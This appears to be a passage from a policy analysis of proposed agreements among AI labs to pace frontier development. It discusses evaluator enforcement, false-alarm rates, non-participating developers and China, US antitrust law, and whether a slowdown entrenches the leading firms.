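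Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators inside labs to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank, whereas an evaluator invited by a lab has no such backing. The pacing model partly answers this objection, because a rival punishes cheating by starting to race when it learns of it. But that threat works only if the danger is large enough for both firms to prefer pacing. If the labs think the danger is small, Karpf is right that evaluators would need legal backing.

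Harsh punishments are also risky when evidence is imperfect. In the middle region of the model, the firms sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any violation. Suppose evaluators check five labs every month, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a violation. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. A real agreement would need milder responses first, such as a second inspection or a temporary increase in the other labs' limits.

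### Developers outside the agreement

Leicht thinks the world faces almost as much risk as before if even one major developer stays out of an agreement. That is true if the danger depends only on the most capable model, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In Gan's model, where the labs' dangers add up, the risk would fall from 75% to roughly 40% if two of the three labs nearly stopped and the third continued as before. A partial agreement therefore reduces risk much more if most of the danger comes from how many labs are doing risky research than if it comes from how far ahead the leader is.

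China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this position may change as Chinese companies find more signs of danger in their own models. The US government has since taken steps toward an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline doesn't limit research.

An agreement among US labs could still last for some time without China. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind and continue at full speed while US labs go at half speed. The Chinese labs would catch up after a year. If they depend partly on copying US advances, a slower frontier would give them less to copy. If that slowed them by a quarter, catching up would take two years. Amodei also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which would delay them further if the restrictions work.

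People disagree about how much of the US lead would be safe to give up. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei has mostly asserted, rather than shown, that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. A small lead in models may not bring military dominance if manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If so, US labs could safely slow down for longer.

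### Competition law

US law may prohibit the kinds of agreement that would work best. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including most agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that courts could treat a coordinated pause this way, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

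The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, which then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal pact is the riskiest version. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor would be easier to defend than a pact, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. Duties to notify and penalties for cheating make a pause more credible, but they also make it easier to prove that an agreement exists.

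Labs could argue that they were protecting the public. An association of engineers tried this defense for its ban on competitive bidding, and the Supreme Court rejected it. A court might be more sympathetic when the possible harm is a catastrophe, but a lab that lost could owe triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

If labs match each other, they may be able to avoid the antitrust problem, because one could announce a cut and the others could follow without any agreement. Some paper makers similarly changed their plans when rivals announced new mills. If labs do not match each other, they need more than an announcement. Felstead suggests guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. The cleanest solution is a law that requires labs to stop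 at certain thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but Felstead considers this the least likely in the near term.

An antitrust exemption would make it easier for the labs to coordinate, but in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for one a "ruse".

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics also suspect that the labs want rules that would keep competitors out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's June proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

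The contest example partly supports the critics. Each lab's expected gain rises from $25 million to $45 million when both cut back, and a cartel would gain in the same way. A lab's enthusiasm for an agreement is therefore weak evidence that it is worried about safety.

Whether a slowdown hurts newcomers depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and a newcomer's is 40. If no lab may exceed 100, the newcomer can catch up, as the follower does under the pacing strategy. If every lab may improve by 20% a year, the leader reaches 120 and the newcomer only 48 after one year, so the gap grows from 60 to 72. OpenAI's proposed limits are closer to a fixed cap. Amodei's limits on the rate of progress could work like the 20% rule, unless they apply only to labs at the frontier.
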